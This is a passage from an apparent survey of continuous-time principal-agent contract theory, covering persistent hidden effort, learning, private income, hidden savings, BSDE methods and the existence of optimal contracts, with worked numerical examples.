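Both parties know K at the start, but afterwards only the manager does. The owner works with K̂, the stock he would have built by following her recommendations. Payoffs in this section are discounted totals without the factor r, so the martingale argument gives

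$$dW_t=\big(rW_t-u(c_t)+h(a_t)\big)dt+Y_t\,(dX_t-\hat K_t\,dt).$$

Suppose r = 0.1, κ = 0.2, and the manager has let K fall 0.1 below K̂. Output is now on average 0.1 a year lower than the owner expects, and this shortfall shrinks by about a fifth each year. If Y stays at 0.6, the manager loses a total of 0.1 × 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2 from the shortfall.

Suppose two continuations of the contract are both worth 1 to a manager who has complied. One keeps Y at 0.6 forever, and the other pays a flat salary. To a manager who neglected the customers, the first is worth only 0.8, but the second is still worth 1. If the owner swapped the first for the second, the manager would be more tempted to neglect the customers. So the owner can no longer replace one continuation with another just because both deliver the same W, which was the step that made W a sufficient summary of the past.

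What she also has to preserve is the value of one more unit of hidden stock. A unit added at time t has shrunk to e^(−κ(s−t)) by time s, and it raises W at the rate Y on whatever is left. Its value to the manager is therefore

$$p_t=E_t\Big[\int_t^\infty e^{-(r+\kappa)(s-t)}\,Y_s\,ds\Big].$$

This p is the information rent, the marginal value to the manager of having a stock that differs from what the owner believes. He works until the cost of another unit of effort equals it:

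$$h'(a_t)=p_t .$$

If the sensitivity Y stays at 0.6 forever, p = 0.6/0.3 = 2. If effort affected only today's output, the same sensitivity would support a marginal cost of 0.6. The manager works harder here because each unit of effort keeps producing output for years, and his pay depends on all of that output.

He also cares about how long that will last. If Y stays at 0.6 but drops to zero when he leaves the firm, p is 1.55 with five years to go and 0.52 with one. His pay is still just as sensitive to results in that last year, but he has almost stopped looking after the customers. To keep him working until his last day, the owner has to make his pay depend on the firm's results after he leaves.

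Like W, p is a forecast, and it moves in the same way:

$$dp_t=\big((r+\kappa)p_t-Y_t\big)dt+Q_t\,(dX_t-\hat K_t\,dt),$$

where Q is its response to each unit of unexpected output. The existing stock is worth K̂/(r + κ) to the owner whatever the contract says, and each unit of effort adds 1/(r + κ). The rest of her profit, G, depends only on W and p:

$$\begin{aligned}rG=\max_{c,\,Y,\,Q}\Big\{&\frac{a}{r+\kappa}-c+\big(rW-u(c)+h(a)\big)G_W+\big((r+\kappa)p-Y\big)G_p\\&+\tfrac12\sigma^2\big(Y^2G_{WW}+2YQ\,G_{Wp}+Q^2G_{pp}\big)\Big\},\qquad h'(a)=p .\end{aligned}$$

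The principal does not choose effort now, because she fixed it earlier when she promised the sensitivities that make up p. Today's Y rewards only work the manager has already done, so she would like to cut it and maintains it only because she committed to it.

At the start she has made no such promises, so she chooses the p that is best for her, where G_p = 0. If G is smooth and strictly concave, the best Y is proportional to −G_p, so the contract begins with zero sensitivity. Intuitively, the first day's output reflects only goodwill that existed before the manager arrived, and sensitivity becomes worthwhile once there is earlier work to reward.

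*Dynamic Contracting with Long-Term Consequences* (Vasama, 2016) studies a related case in which a manager's effort improves his future match with the firm. The optimal contract dismisses managers more often in the early years than is efficient.

### When a larger deviation pays

The condition h′(a) = p rules out only small deviations. That was enough in Sannikov's model, because the gain from a long deviation was the sum of the gains at each instant. Here, past neglect changes what the manager gains from neglect today. Suppose p rises after good results and falls after bad ones. A manager who lets the stock run down produces bad results, which lower p, and with a lower p he loses less from the missing stock. He may then gain from a long spell of neglect even though he would lose from a short one.

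Economists usually use the first-order approach anyway, in which they impose the local condition, find the best contract that satisfies it, and then check that no larger deviation would make the manager better off. For this check, they need only an upper bound on the manager's payoff after each deviation, provided the bound equals W when he hasn't deviated.

For the goodwill model we can find such a bound by hand. Let Δ = K − K̂ be the gap, let the cost of effort be quadratic with second derivative h″, and try

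$$W+p\,\Delta+\tfrac12m\,\Delta^2$$

for some constant m. If the manager exerts x more effort than recommended, his payoff so far plus the discounted bound drifts at a rate proportional to

$$-\tfrac12h''x^2+m\,\Delta\,x-\Big[m\big(\kappa+\tfrac r2\big)-Q\Big]\Delta^2 .$$

If this is never positive, the sum can't rise on average, and no deviation earns him more than W. The most favourable choice of m is h″(κ + r/2), and the requirement becomes

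$$Q\ \le\ \frac{h''\,(r+2\kappa)^2}{8}.$$

With h″ = 1, r = 0.1 and κ = 0.2, the limit is about 0.031. So if p is 2, one unit of unexpected output may raise it to at most 2.031. A contract whose sensitivities follow a fixed timetable has Q = 0, so it always satisfies the limit. A contract that exceeds the limit might still be incentive-compatible, but we can't use this bound to prove it.

The limit is proportional to h″ because a strongly curved effort cost discourages large changes in effort. If the cost is nearly linear, the manager is almost indifferent between working and idling, so even a slight extra incentive to idle, created by his past neglect, can make him stop working.

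### When the owner learns from output

Often neither party knows how profitable the firm is, and both try to infer it from the accounts. He, Wei and colleagues, in *Optimal Long-Term Contracting with Learning* (2017), add an unknown profitability θ to Holmström and Milgrom's model, so that output follows

$$dX_t=(a_t+\theta_t)\,dt+\sigma\,dB_t .$$

Profitability follows a Brownian motion. The owner raises her estimate of it by κ for each unit of unexpected output. The factor κ is constant because changes in profitability add uncertainty at the same rate as the information in the accounts reduces it.

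A manager who shirks lowers output. The owner thinks he worked, so she blames the firm and marks down its profitability. He knows better. From then on he can beat her expectations without any extra effort, until later accounts have corrected her estimate. One unit of missing effort opens a gap of κ between the two estimates, and the gap closes at rate κ. If we ignore for the moment that his marginal utility changes over time, his incentive condition is

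$$h'(a_t)=Y_t-p_t,\qquad p_t=E_t\Big[\int_t^\infty\kappa\,e^{-(r+\kappa)(s-t)}\,Y_s\,ds\Big].$$

Today's sensitivity encourages effort as before, but the information rent now works against it. With a constant Y,

$$h'(a)=\frac{r}{r+\kappa}\,Y .$$

At r = 0.1, κ = 0.2 and Y = 0.6, the incentive falls by two thirds, to 0.2. Output the manager withholds today comes back to him later, unit for unit, as positive surprises, so he loses only from the delay. A very patient manager would hardly work. DeMarzo and Sannikov make the same point in *Learning in Dynamic Incentive Contracts* about their model, where the sensitivity of the manager's payoff has to cover both moral hazard and asymmetric information.

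He and colleagues give the manager exponential utility, so his wealth doesn't affect his choices and W drops out of the problem. Only p is left as a state variable. If Y is measured in money, α is his risk aversion and effort costs a²/2, the owner maximises

$$E\Big[\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\Big(a_t-\tfrac12a_t^2-\tfrac12\alpha r\sigma^2\,Y_t^2\Big)dt\Big],\qquad a_t=Y_t-p_t .$$

If profitability were known, p would be zero and the best contract would have a constant Y of 1/(1 + αrσ²). With learning, a sensitivity promised for a later year weakens the manager's incentives in all the years before it, so the owner front-loads incentives.

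We can see how strongly by looking for the best contract with a fixed timetable, which He and colleagues solve in closed form. Take r = 0.1, κ = 0.2 and αrσ² = 1:

| Year | Sensitivity Y | Information rent p | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Known profitability, any year | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

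All three quantities fall by about 12% a year. The owner earns 0.76 with the timetable, compared with 0.50 under the best constant sensitivity, which is 0.3 and induces effort of only 0.1. She would earn 2.5 if profitability were known. After ten years she would want to restart the timetable, but the timetable wouldn't work if the manager expected that. Under a series of short contracts, He and colleagues find, effort is constant because each new owner ignores the effect of her incentives on earlier years.

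The principal can do better still by letting incentives depend on results. The manager values the pleasant surprises less when he is already doing well, because his marginal utility is lower then. The same sensitivity of pay to results therefore creates less rent after good performance than after bad, so the best contract raises incentives after good results, much as stock options do. Zhiguo He and colleagues connect this to hedge funds, whose managers get a share of profits only above the fund's previous peak.

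That dependence on results is exactly what makes large deviations a worry. To rule them out, He and colleagues bound the manager's payoff by a function of both his secret savings and the gap between the two estimates, a method they take from Sannikov's 2014 work on long-run incentives. One version of their condition limits the response of p to a unit of unexpected output to

$$\kappa\sqrt{r+2\kappa-\kappa^2},$$

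or about 0.14 in the example. They can check it only after computing the contract, but report that their numerical examples satisfy it easily.

When the manager has limited liability, the owner can also control his rent by closing the firm. *Learning, Termination, and Payout Policy in Dynamic Incentive Contracts* (DeMarzo and Sannikov, 2017) models a firm that investors can shut down, with both parties learning about its profitability. A manager who lowers the investors' estimate of profitability benefits only while the firm survives. With a constant Y of 0.6 and the same r and κ, his rent is 0.4 if the firm lasts forever and 0.31 if it will close in five years, so the remaining incentive rises from 0.2 to 0.29.

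When a young firm is short of cash, poor results permanently raise the level of profitability below which investors will close it. Investors close some firms that would be worth keeping if the manager's effort were visible. Once a firm matures, the closure level stays fixed and the firm starts to pay dividends. Its dividends are smoother than its earnings because it uses earnings surprises to adjust its financial slack to the new estimate of profitability. If profitability reflects only the manager's own ability, which he could take elsewhere, giving him ordinary shares is optimal.

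DeMarzo and Sannikov keep effort at the first-best level throughout. He and colleagues let effort vary but drop limited liability. A contract that chose effort, closure and dividends together would need at least W, p and the estimate of profitability as state variables.

### Income that only the agent sees

The hidden quantity can also be something the agent does not choose. Williams (2011), in *Persistent Private Information*, studies a risk-averse agent whose income fluctuates and returns to its average at rate κ. A risk-neutral insurer wants to smooth the agent's consumption but has to rely on the agent's income reports, and the agent consumes any income he does not report.

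A lie about a persistent income is also a lie about the future, since someone with a low income today will probably have a low one next year. The insurer therefore needs the agent's promised marginal utility as well as W:

$$p_t=E_t\Big[\int_t^\infty e^{-(r+\kappa)(s-t)}\,u'(c_s)\,ds\Big].$$

The agent reports honestly only if W rises by at least p for each extra dollar he reports. When income reverts to its average faster, a dollar hidden today is a weaker predictor of later ones, and p is smaller.

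With exponential utility, Williams found an explicit contract in which p stays proportional to W. Each dollar of unexpected income changes the agent's consumption permanently by

$$\frac{r}{r+\kappa}$$

dollars. At r = 0.1 and κ = 0.2 he bears a third of the shock. If shocks are permanent (κ = 0) he bears all of it and gets no insurance. His consumption also drifts upwards without limit, the opposite of a well-known result for private information without persistence, where the agent's consumption and utility sink without limit. Economists call that result immiseration.

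Bloedel, Krishna and Strulovici (2023), in *Persistent Private Information Revisited*, showed that this contract isn't optimal unless shocks are permanent. They noticed that the agent would consume exactly the same amounts if he had no insurer at all and simply saved and borrowed at the market interest rate r. An insurer who runs his savings account can improve on this by taxing the interest. If the after-tax rate is r̂, the agent's exposure to income shocks becomes r̂/(r̂ + κ), and the cost of hidden income to the insurer is proportional to

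$$r\log\frac r{\hat r}+\hat r-r+\tfrac12\alpha^2\sigma^2\Big(\frac{\hat r}{\hat r+\kappa}\Big)^2 .$$

The terms before the square measure the loss from distorting the timing of the agent's consumption. They are zero at r̂ = r, and a small tax raises them by less than it lowers the last term, the cost of the risk he bears, so some tax always helps when κ is positive. With r = 0.1, κ = 0.2 and ασ = 0.5, the best tax takes about 15% of the interest and lowers the cost of hidden income by 11%.

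The mistake was in a numerical step, where Williams chose the starting ratio of p to W from a plotted solution and concluded that the ratio should stay constant. Bloedel and colleagues show that the best ratio starts lower and at first falls further, at least among contracts that satisfy the local condition. Under some regularity conditions, even the best tax doesn't give the optimal contract. Nobody has yet found the optimal contract for incomes that revert to an average.

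The proof of incentive compatibility had gaps too. Williams assumed that the agent can't report more income than he has, which is reasonable if he must deposit what he reports. But the proof requires that he never report an *increase* larger than the true one, so an agent who once hid 100 dollars could never return to reporting his true income. The paper also didn't limit how fast under-reporting could grow. An agent who under-reports by an amount that grows faster than the interest rate can consume more than an honest one at every date, like a borrower who repays each loan with a bigger one.

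Bloedel and colleagues close both gaps for all their taxed savings accounts without using the first-order approach. They match every pattern of lies to a plan for saving and borrowing in the account. The best plan is known and corresponds to telling the truth, so no lie does better, as long as lies can't grow faster than the account's interest rate.

Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina (2025) prove that the optimal contract always leads to immiseration in the long run when the agent's hidden type moves between finitely many values and can eventually reach any of them from any other. Such a model can approximate Williams's as closely as one likes, so immiseration probably occurs there too, except when shocks are permanent.

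With finitely many types, the insurer can also avoid the first-order approach by keeping a separate W for each type the agent might be, so she knows what every possible liar would get. This requires one state variable per type, which is manageable for two types but not for a fine grid of incomes, whereas p handles a continuum of incomes with one extra number.

### Why the manager wants to save secretly

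The manager in Sannikov's model would save secretly if he could, because the contract makes 1/u′(c) a martingale, which means his marginal utility is expected to rise. In the earlier example with u = √c, where √c is 0.5 today and 0.4 or 0.6 later with equal odds, marginal utility is 1 today and averages 1.04 later. If his savings earn r, a dollar saved is worth 4% more to him than a dollar spent today.

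The owner wants him in this position because a manager with savings has less to fear from a bad result. Once he can save in secret, she has to set his pay so that he doesn't want to. If the account's interest rate equals his discount rate, his marginal utility itself must then be a martingale, which is the Euler equation. She can't set his pay freely from one moment to the next, so his current marginal utility becomes a state variable alongside W. She controls only how it responds to output.

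Even that may not be enough. Suppose the manager can only work or idle, work raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 3/4 and costs him 1 unit of utility, and u = √c as before. The owner pays him 4 today. Tomorrow she pays 9 if today's work succeeded and 1 if it failed. This is his total utility under four plans:

| | Saves nothing | Saves 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 3.50 | 3.45 |
| Idles | 3.50 | 3.58 |

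If he works, he doesn't want to save, because his marginal utility is 0.25 today and averages 0.25 tomorrow. If he doesn't save, he has no reason to idle. The contract therefore deters idling alone and saving alone, but he gains by doing both. Each makes the other more attractive, because idling makes failure more likely and savings are most valuable after failure.

With two effort levels, this problem arises whenever the owner gives the manager only the minimum incentive to work. He is then indifferent between working and idling, so any gain from saving while idling makes him prefer to idle. If effort can vary continuously and its cost is convex enough, a small reduction in effort by itself makes him worse off. Whether that loss outweighs the gain from saving depends on the whole contract.

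### Cases where someone has checked

Williams (2015), in *A Solvable Continuous Time Dynamic Principal-Agent Model*, removes the difficulty by assuming that both parties have exponential utility and that the agent's effort has a monetary cost of a²/2. The agent's marginal utility is then always the same multiple of W, so the extra state variable is redundant and the owner's equation has an explicit solution.

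Williams couldn't guarantee in advance that this solution was incentive-compatible. A general theorem would do it if the expression the manager maximises were concave in his wealth, consumption and effort together. This is hard to verify and fails in Williams's model, although the contract turns out to be sound. So Williams solved the manager's own problem under the contract, letting him save and shirk as he pleased. A manager with secret savings s gets

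$$W\,e^{-\alpha rs},$$

where W is negative, and his best effort is the same for every s. He would spend the interest on any savings he had, but starting from nothing he has no wish to build them up. Saving doesn't make idling more attractive, and the trouble in the table above never arises.

The explicit solution also shows what secret saving costs. In one of Williams's examples, a unit of effort produces 0.5, the interest rate is 15% and risk aversion is 2. Solving the equations at σ = 1 gives:

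| What the owner sees | Effort | Manager's share of output | Tax on his savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and savings | 0.50 | – | none |
| Savings only | 0.35 | 71% | 10% |
| Neither | 0.32 | 65% | none |

If the owner can see the agent's savings, she taxes them and can give him a larger share of output. Otherwise she can't tax them and accepts less effort. In both cases, a fixed share, a fixed payment and a savings account are enough to implement the contract. Hidden savings add little to the owner's loss in these examples. When the noise is large, the loss is about a fifth greater than with hidden effort alone.

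Exponential utility is convenient because it removes wealth effects, but these effects drive much of Sannikov's contract, including the golden parachute. *Optimal Asset Management Contracts With Hidden Savings* (Sebastian Di Tella and Yuliy Sannikov, 2021) covers a case with wealth effects. According to *Principal-Agent Problems with Hidden Savings in Continuous Time* (Nakajima, 2021), the agent in that case manages an investment whose returns only he sees, as in DeMarzo and Sannikov's model of a manager who can take the cash, but he is risk-averse, with power utility. Di Tella and Sannikov prove that the first-order approach is valid if the contract meets one further condition, and that the optimal contract meets it.

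Their condition requires the agent's precautionary motive for saving to weaken after bad outcomes. An agent who steals lowers the reported returns. If bad returns also made him keener to hold savings, the stolen money would be worth more to him just when he had it, as in the example with two effort levels. The condition prevents stealing and saving from reinforcing each other. Like the limit on Q in the goodwill model, it restricts how the motive to deviate responds to results, and one can check it on a computed contract without solving for every possible deviation.

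For other utility functions, no comparable condition is known for a manager whose effort is hidden. Nakajima explains that the standard proof fails because its theorem requires the manager's objective to be jointly concave in consumption, effort and sensitivity, but the objective contains the product of sensitivity and effort, Ya, which isn't concave. Nakajima avoids the theorem by writing an HJB equation for the manager that depends on the whole history of output. Among contracts under which the manager chooses to save nothing, the owner's problem then takes the same form as under the first-order approach, with one equation for W and one for marginal utility. This method doesn't need a special utility function.

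This justifies using the two equations to search for a contract, but the manager must still choose to save nothing under the contract they produce. Checking this generally requires computing the contract, solving the manager's problem with his savings as an additional state, and confirming that a manager with no savings can get no more than W. Learning makes the check harder. With general preferences, He et al. count up to four state variables for the owner: the estimate of profitability, W, the information rent and marginal utility. The manager's problem adds his actual savings and his private estimate, so checking such a contract takes more computation than finding it.

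## Reducing general contract problems to control problems

It is hard to work out a manager's best reply to an arbitrary pay rule. In *Dynamic programming approach to Principal-Agent problems*, Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi (2017) instead look for the most profitable contract among those whose best reply is obvious, and prove that no other contract earns the owner more. Their theorem covers a manager who gets a single payment at a fixed date T. It allows almost any utility functions, and the effects of effort can depend on the whole past path of output.

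### Contracts with an obvious best reply

Let the manager get utility U(ξ) from the payment ξ, leave out discounting, and keep output as dX = a dt + σ dB. The owner picks a starting promise W₀ and, at each moment, a sensitivity Y that may depend on all output so far. She adds these up to

$$W_T=W_0+\int_0^TY_t\,dX_t-\int_0^Th^*(Y_t)\,dt ,$$

where h*(Y) is again the most the manager can get out of a sensitivity of Y after subtracting the cost of his effort. At date T, she pays him the ξ for which U(ξ) = W_T.

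Sannikov's incentive proof still applies. The manager gets W₀ if he almost always chooses the effort that maximises Ya − h(a), and less otherwise.

The owner now has an ordinary control problem. She chooses Y, the state variables are X and W, and her profit at date T is a known function of them. If the costs and effects of effort don't depend on past output, she promises the manager exactly what he requires to sign. He gets no more than that, unlike in Sannikov's example, because payments here can be negative, which lets her give him incentives even when W is low.

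### Why no other contract does better

Take any payment rule ξ. To show that it belongs to this family, we need a W and a Y that satisfy

$$dW_t=-h^*(Y_t)\,dt+Y_t\,dX_t,\qquad W_T=U(\xi).$$

This is a backward stochastic differential equation (BSDE). Its final value is random and W at time t may depend only on output up to t, so we can't simply run it backwards in time, as we could an ordinary differential equation with a known final value. It still has a solution because Y is also unknown. We choose Y so that W changes with new output by just enough to reach the right value at T.

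Without the h* term, this would be the martingale representation theorem. Pardoux and Peng extended that theorem to equations with such a term, provided the term doesn't change too quickly with W and Y. Cvitanić and colleagues meet this condition by limiting how much effort can affect output. Every contract they allow therefore has the required form when the manager can't change the volatility, so the owner loses nothing by considering only this family.

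If effort costs ½ka², we can even write down the solution:

$$W_t=k\sigma^2\log E^0\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{U(\xi)}{k\sigma^2}\Big)\,\Big|\,X_s,\ s\le t\Big],$$

where E⁰ is the average if the manager never works. Suppose k = 1, σ² = 0.5, output starts at zero, and the manager gets a bonus worth 1 unit of utility if output is positive after a year. If he idled, he would have a 50% chance of getting it. The formula gives W₀ = 0.717. He works enough to raise his chance to 88%, and this effort costs him 0.164 on average.

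The sensitivity Y starts at 0.43. With a hundredth of a year left, it is 4.3 if output is exactly zero, but almost zero if output is 0.5 or −0.5. So even an all-or-nothing bonus can be written as a starting promise plus accumulated sensitivities.

### Holmström and Milgrom's linear contract

In Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 model, the manager has exponential utility with risk aversion R, and effort costs him ½ka² in money. Let the owner be risk-neutral, and measure W as the sure sum he would accept in place of the rest of the contract. The family of contracts becomes

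$$\xi=W_0+\int_0^TY_t\,dX_t+\tfrac12\int_0^T\Big(R\sigma^2-\frac1k\Big)Y_t^2\,dt .$$

The Rσ² term compensates him for risk. The 1/k term takes back the part of his reward for effort that exceeds the cost of the effort. His best reply is a = Y/k, and the owner's expected profit is

$$-W_0+E\Big[\int_0^T\Big(\frac{Y_t}{k}-\frac{Y_t^2}{2k}-\tfrac12R\sigma^2Y_t^2\Big)dt\Big].$$

She can maximise this separately at each moment, which gives

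$$Y=\frac1{1+kR\sigma^2}.$$

With k = 1, R = 2 and σ² = 0.5, the manager's share of output is 0.5. His effort is 0.5, and the owner earns 0.25 a year before paying W₀. If she could see his effort, it would be 1 and her earnings would be 0.5. For these numbers the terms in Y² cancel, so his pay is W₀ plus half of total output.

The contract is linear because the expression inside the integral contains no W, X or t. With exponential utility, the compensation the manager requires for bearing risk doesn't depend on his wealth, and the noise and the cost of effort don't change. The owner therefore has no reason to change the manager's share after good or bad results. Paying him a constant share of every change in output amounts to paying him that share of the total change.

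Varying the manager's share of output would cost the principal money. If she raised it to 0.75 after good results and cut it to 0.25 after bad ones, she would earn 0.1875 a year instead of 0.25. If she were as risk-averse as the manager, she would leave him two-thirds of output to pass on some of her own risk.

With other utility functions, the best Y generally varies with past results. If effort has a quadratic cost in utility, though, the final payment may still depend only on final output. Writing U_P for the owner's utility, Cvitanić and colleagues recover the rule

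$$\frac{U_P'(X_T-\xi)}{U'(\xi)}=\frac{U_P(X_T-\xi)}{k\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

If the owner could see effort, the left-hand side would be constant, as Borch's rule for sharing risk requires. With hidden effort, it rises with the owner's utility, so the manager gets more after good results than risk-sharing alone would give him.

For example, in the test problem that Ludkovski and colleagues used for their neural networks, a manager with logarithmic utility raises the firm's growth. The best contract pays him a constant plus half of the firm's final value. The example leaves out a condition this solution needs, which is that the sure payment worth W₀ to him must be at least half of the firm's initial value. Otherwise the constant is negative, and a large enough loss would make his pay negative, where logarithmic utility isn't defined.

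### When the manager also chooses the risk

A fund manager chooses how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. The owner can't see either choice, but she can infer the volatility from output. If she divides a year into n short intervals, squares the change in output over each and adds up the squares, she gets the realised variance. Its typical error is √(2/n) times the true variance, which is 9% with 250 daily observations and 1% with 20,000. With continuous observation, there is no error. She may still not know which risks he took, since different mixtures of investments can have the same total variance.

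The contract can therefore also depend on realised variance, which we write as ⟨X⟩:

$$W_T=W_0+\int_0^TY_t\,dX_t+\tfrac12\int_0^T\Gamma_t\,d\langle X\rangle_t-\int_0^TH(Y_t,\Gamma_t)\,dt,$$

$$H(Y,\Gamma)=\max_{a,\,\sigma}\Big\{Ya+\tfrac12\Gamma\sigma^2-h(a,\sigma)\Big\}.$$

Γ determines how much the contract rewards or penalizes variance. By the same argument as before, the manager's best response is the effort and volatility that attain the maximum in the definition of H.

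We can add this choice to Holmström and Milgrom's model. Let k = 1, give the owner exponential utility with risk aversion η, and let the manager reduce the variance at a cost to himself. The best contract gives him a share Y of output and deducts

$$\tfrac12\eta(1-Y)^2$$

for each unit of realised variance. This is the owner's cost of bearing her part of the risk, so the deduction makes the manager consider her risk as well as his own. If R = η = 2 and he chooses a variance of 0.5, his share is two-thirds and the deduction is about 0.056 a year. A risk-neutral owner would deduct nothing, because the manager would already bear the whole cost of the risk. Cvitanić and colleagues had found the same general form for delegated portfolio management, where pay is linear in output and also depends on its realised variance.

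Sometimes the manager can change the risk at no cost. Suppose he chooses an exposure β to an investment that earns 0.4β a year on average with volatility β. A flat wage leaves him indifferent, so he does whatever the owner asks, but it also leaves her with all the risk. Cvitanić and colleagues remark that this attains the first best, which isn't true when both parties are risk-averse. With R = η = 2, the investment is worth 0.04 a year to her under a flat wage and 0.08 if they share the results equally. An equal share also makes the manager choose the exposure that is best for both of them, 0.4. For other utility functions, Cvitanić and colleagues look for a pay rule that also gives him a strict incentive to choose the best exposure.

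### Second-order BSDEs

Ordinary BSDEs are no longer enough to prove that this family is large enough when the manager can change the volatility. Changing only his effort alters the probabilities of the output paths, but changing the volatility alters which paths are possible. For example, a path with a realised variance of 0.5 over a year can't occur if he keeps the variance at 1. The equation for W therefore has to hold under every volatility he might choose, and no single set of probabilities covers them all.

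A second-order BSDE meets this requirement by adding a term K:

$$U(\xi)=W_0+\int_0^TY_t\,dX_t-\int_0^Tf(Y_t,\sigma_t^2)\,dt-K_T .$$

Here f(Y, σ²) is the most the manager can gain when the sensitivity is Y and the variance is σ². K starts at zero and never falls. It measures what he loses by choosing the wrong volatility, so it stays at zero if his choice is optimal.

For a contract with a price on variance, K grows at the rate H(Y, Γ) − f(Y, σ²) − ½Γσ². In an arbitrary contract, K might jump. Cvitanić and colleagues therefore replace K with its average over the preceding ε units of time. This average grows at a definite rate, and they look for a Γ that produces that rate. The new contract penalises wrong choices slightly differently, but the manager's best replies are the same. K is zero under those replies in both contracts, so the manager's pay and the owner's profit are exactly the same.

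The proof also has to define the integral of Y along each path of output, whatever volatility produced the path. This step assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute.

Chiusolo and Hubert (2025; preprint 2024) give a simpler method in *A new approach to principal-agent problems with volatility control*. They start with an easier problem in which the owner dictates the realised variance. The manager can then change only the probabilities of paths, so an ordinary BSDE describes his continuation value. The owner's best profit in this problem is an upper bound on what she can earn when the manager chooses the variance. They show that contracts with a suitable Γ reach this bound, because the owner can see the realised variance and penalise any departure from the one she wants.

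This route still uses the continuum hypothesis, and it requires every martingale in the model to be expressible in terms of output, which the original theorem doesn't assume. Chiusolo and Hubert also give a counterexample in which the original contract form isn't optimal because another assumption doesn't hold.

When the cost of effort isn't convex, there are some efforts that no sensitivity induces. A price on variance can fail for the same reason. If a middle level of variance costs the manager too much compared with the levels on either side, no price makes him choose it. But the owner can observe realised variance, so she could still get that level by fining him heavily for any other.

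Avoiding second-order BSDEs should also help with several managers, since nobody has yet developed a theory of systems of such equations.

### Contracts that end at a random date

Sannikov's contract ends when W reaches a boundary, which could happen at any time. *Random horizon principal-agent problem* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to contracts of this kind. The owner now also chooses a flow of pay and an end date that depends on past output. The chance that the contract lasts longer than n years must shrink to zero as n grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the manager's choices.

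The extension also covers a manager who can quit, if the owner pays him nothing more once he leaves. The owner can end the contract as soon as W falls to the value of quitting. Until then he prefers to stay, so she can treat him as if he couldn't quit.

Hidden effort can keep the owner from earning the first best when the contract's end date is random, even if the manager is risk-neutral and able to bear losses. With a fixed date and fixed discount rates, the owner can earn the first best by selling him the output for a set price. But if the price is due when the contract ends and his effort affects the end date, he may change his effort just to postpone the payment. Lin and colleagues give an exact condition for the owner to earn the first best anyway.

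In their explicit example, the owner discounts the future and the manager doesn't, so she gains by delaying his pay, as in the degenerate case that Possamaï and Touzi found. The printed solution ends the contract when W reaches zero, but according to the paper's own formula for the owner's profit, at every W continuing is better than stopping. She would want to postpone the end forever, so no contract that eventually ends is optimal.

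### Does an optimal contract exist?

The reduction gives the owner a control problem, but that problem may have no solution. The usual existence proof requires the HJB equation to have a smooth solution. Standard theorems don't guarantee this, because a single noise moves both X and W and the owner chooses how strongly it moves W. Limits on pay make the problem harder. If the payment must lie between zero and the value of the project, the boundary conditions are themselves solutions of other differential equations.

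Kršek and Possamaï (2023), in *Randomisation with moral hazard*, avoid the HJB equation by letting the manager randomise his effort. To see why this helps, suppose he alternates between effort 0 and effort 1 every day, then every hour, then every minute. His average effort is always 0.5 and, with h = a²/2, his average cost is 0.25. But a constant effort of 0.5 costs only 0.125, so the limit of these plans is an even mixture of 0 and 1 rather than an ordinary effort plan.

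Once the model includes such mixtures, an optimal contract exists if contracts stay within suitable bounds. This is because any sequence of contracts whose profits approach the best possible value then has a subsequence that converges to a contract, and this limiting contract earns the best possible profit. The argument works even with infinitely many restrictions on pay.

However, the limit may depend on random events that output doesn't reveal. Kršek and Possamaï suggest either including enough additional randomness in the model from the start or restricting the owner to contracts of feedback form. With that restriction, an optimal contract may again fail to exist. They note that the same problem, though unmentioned, already affected the theorem of Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi.

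Chen, Qian and Qiao (2025), in *Existence of Optimal Contracts for Principal-Agent Problem with Drift Control*, prove smoothness directly for quadratic effort costs and pay that depends only on final output. They use the fact that, under the best contract,

$$F+k\sigma^2F_W$$

stays constant as output arrives (written here for a constant σ). Each value of this constant corresponds to one pay rule, given by the modified Borch rule above. Under that pay rule, the exponential of W/(kσ²) solves a version of the heat equation, so W is a smooth function of time and output.

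The surfaces that W traces out for different constants fill the whole space of X, W and t without crossing, so each point corresponds to exactly one constant. Once we know these constants, F solves a linear equation whose solution is also smooth.

Chen and colleagues assume that the HJB equation has only one viscosity solution. They also require the manager's utility to take every real value and to grow at most linearly, and its inverse to do the same. These conditions rule out square-root, logarithmic and exponential utility, which most examples in the literature use. Their result needs no randomisation but doesn't cover limited liability, which Kršek and Possamaï's approach can include.

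### Several kinds of pay at once

*A General Model for Continuous Time Principal-Agent Problem Under Hidden Action*, from July 2026, combines a final payment with a signing bonus and continuous pay. The continuous part changes by

$$dS_t=c_t\,dt+\beta_t\,dX_t ,$$

so the owner can pay the manager a share β of each surprise immediately. In Sannikov's model, pay is a flow, so the reward for a surprise has to come through W. Here the payments go into a private savings account. The account balance can jump about with output while the manager's consumption stays smooth.

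The owner sees neither his effort nor his consumption, so he might idle and save together. The model has a condition that rules out such profitable combinations without a separate check. It applies if he has exponential utility from consumption and his marginal utility of final wealth lies between two positive bounds, m and M. With σ = 1, the condition is

$$4LTM^2<\lambda m ,$$

where λ is his risk aversion over consumption and L is the most that his best effort can rise per unit of sensitivity. His payoff is then strictly concave in his consumption plan, so the local condition identifies the best plan. With L = 1, λ = 2, m = 0.9 and M = 1, the contract can last at most 0.45 years. The condition is easy to check, but it is restrictive, since it covers only short contracts or managers whose effort responds little to incentives.

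The model's solvable example has no final payment, and both parties value final wealth linearly. The best contract sets β = 1, whatever the manager's attitude to risk in consumption, so he bears all the noise in output and works as hard as in the first best. The contract again amounts to selling the firm to a risk-neutral manager. The size of the signing bonus doesn't matter, because later pay can offset it.

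If the owner can't use β, she has to reproduce the same incentives with a flow of pay. Total pay would have to match output up to the final moment, but a flow with a bounded rate can't adjust fast enough to match the noise in output just before the end. She can approach the same profit without reaching it, so an optimal contract doesn't exist.

The paper's introduction presents this equality of profits as general. But the example also includes a direct loss to the owner of κ(1 − β)² a year, so setting β to zero costs her κ a year. The paper's own calculation therefore gives equal profits only if κ is zero.

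## Several agents under one principal

Now let the owner employ N managers, each with his own output,

$$dX_i=a_i\,dt+\sigma\,dB_i .$$

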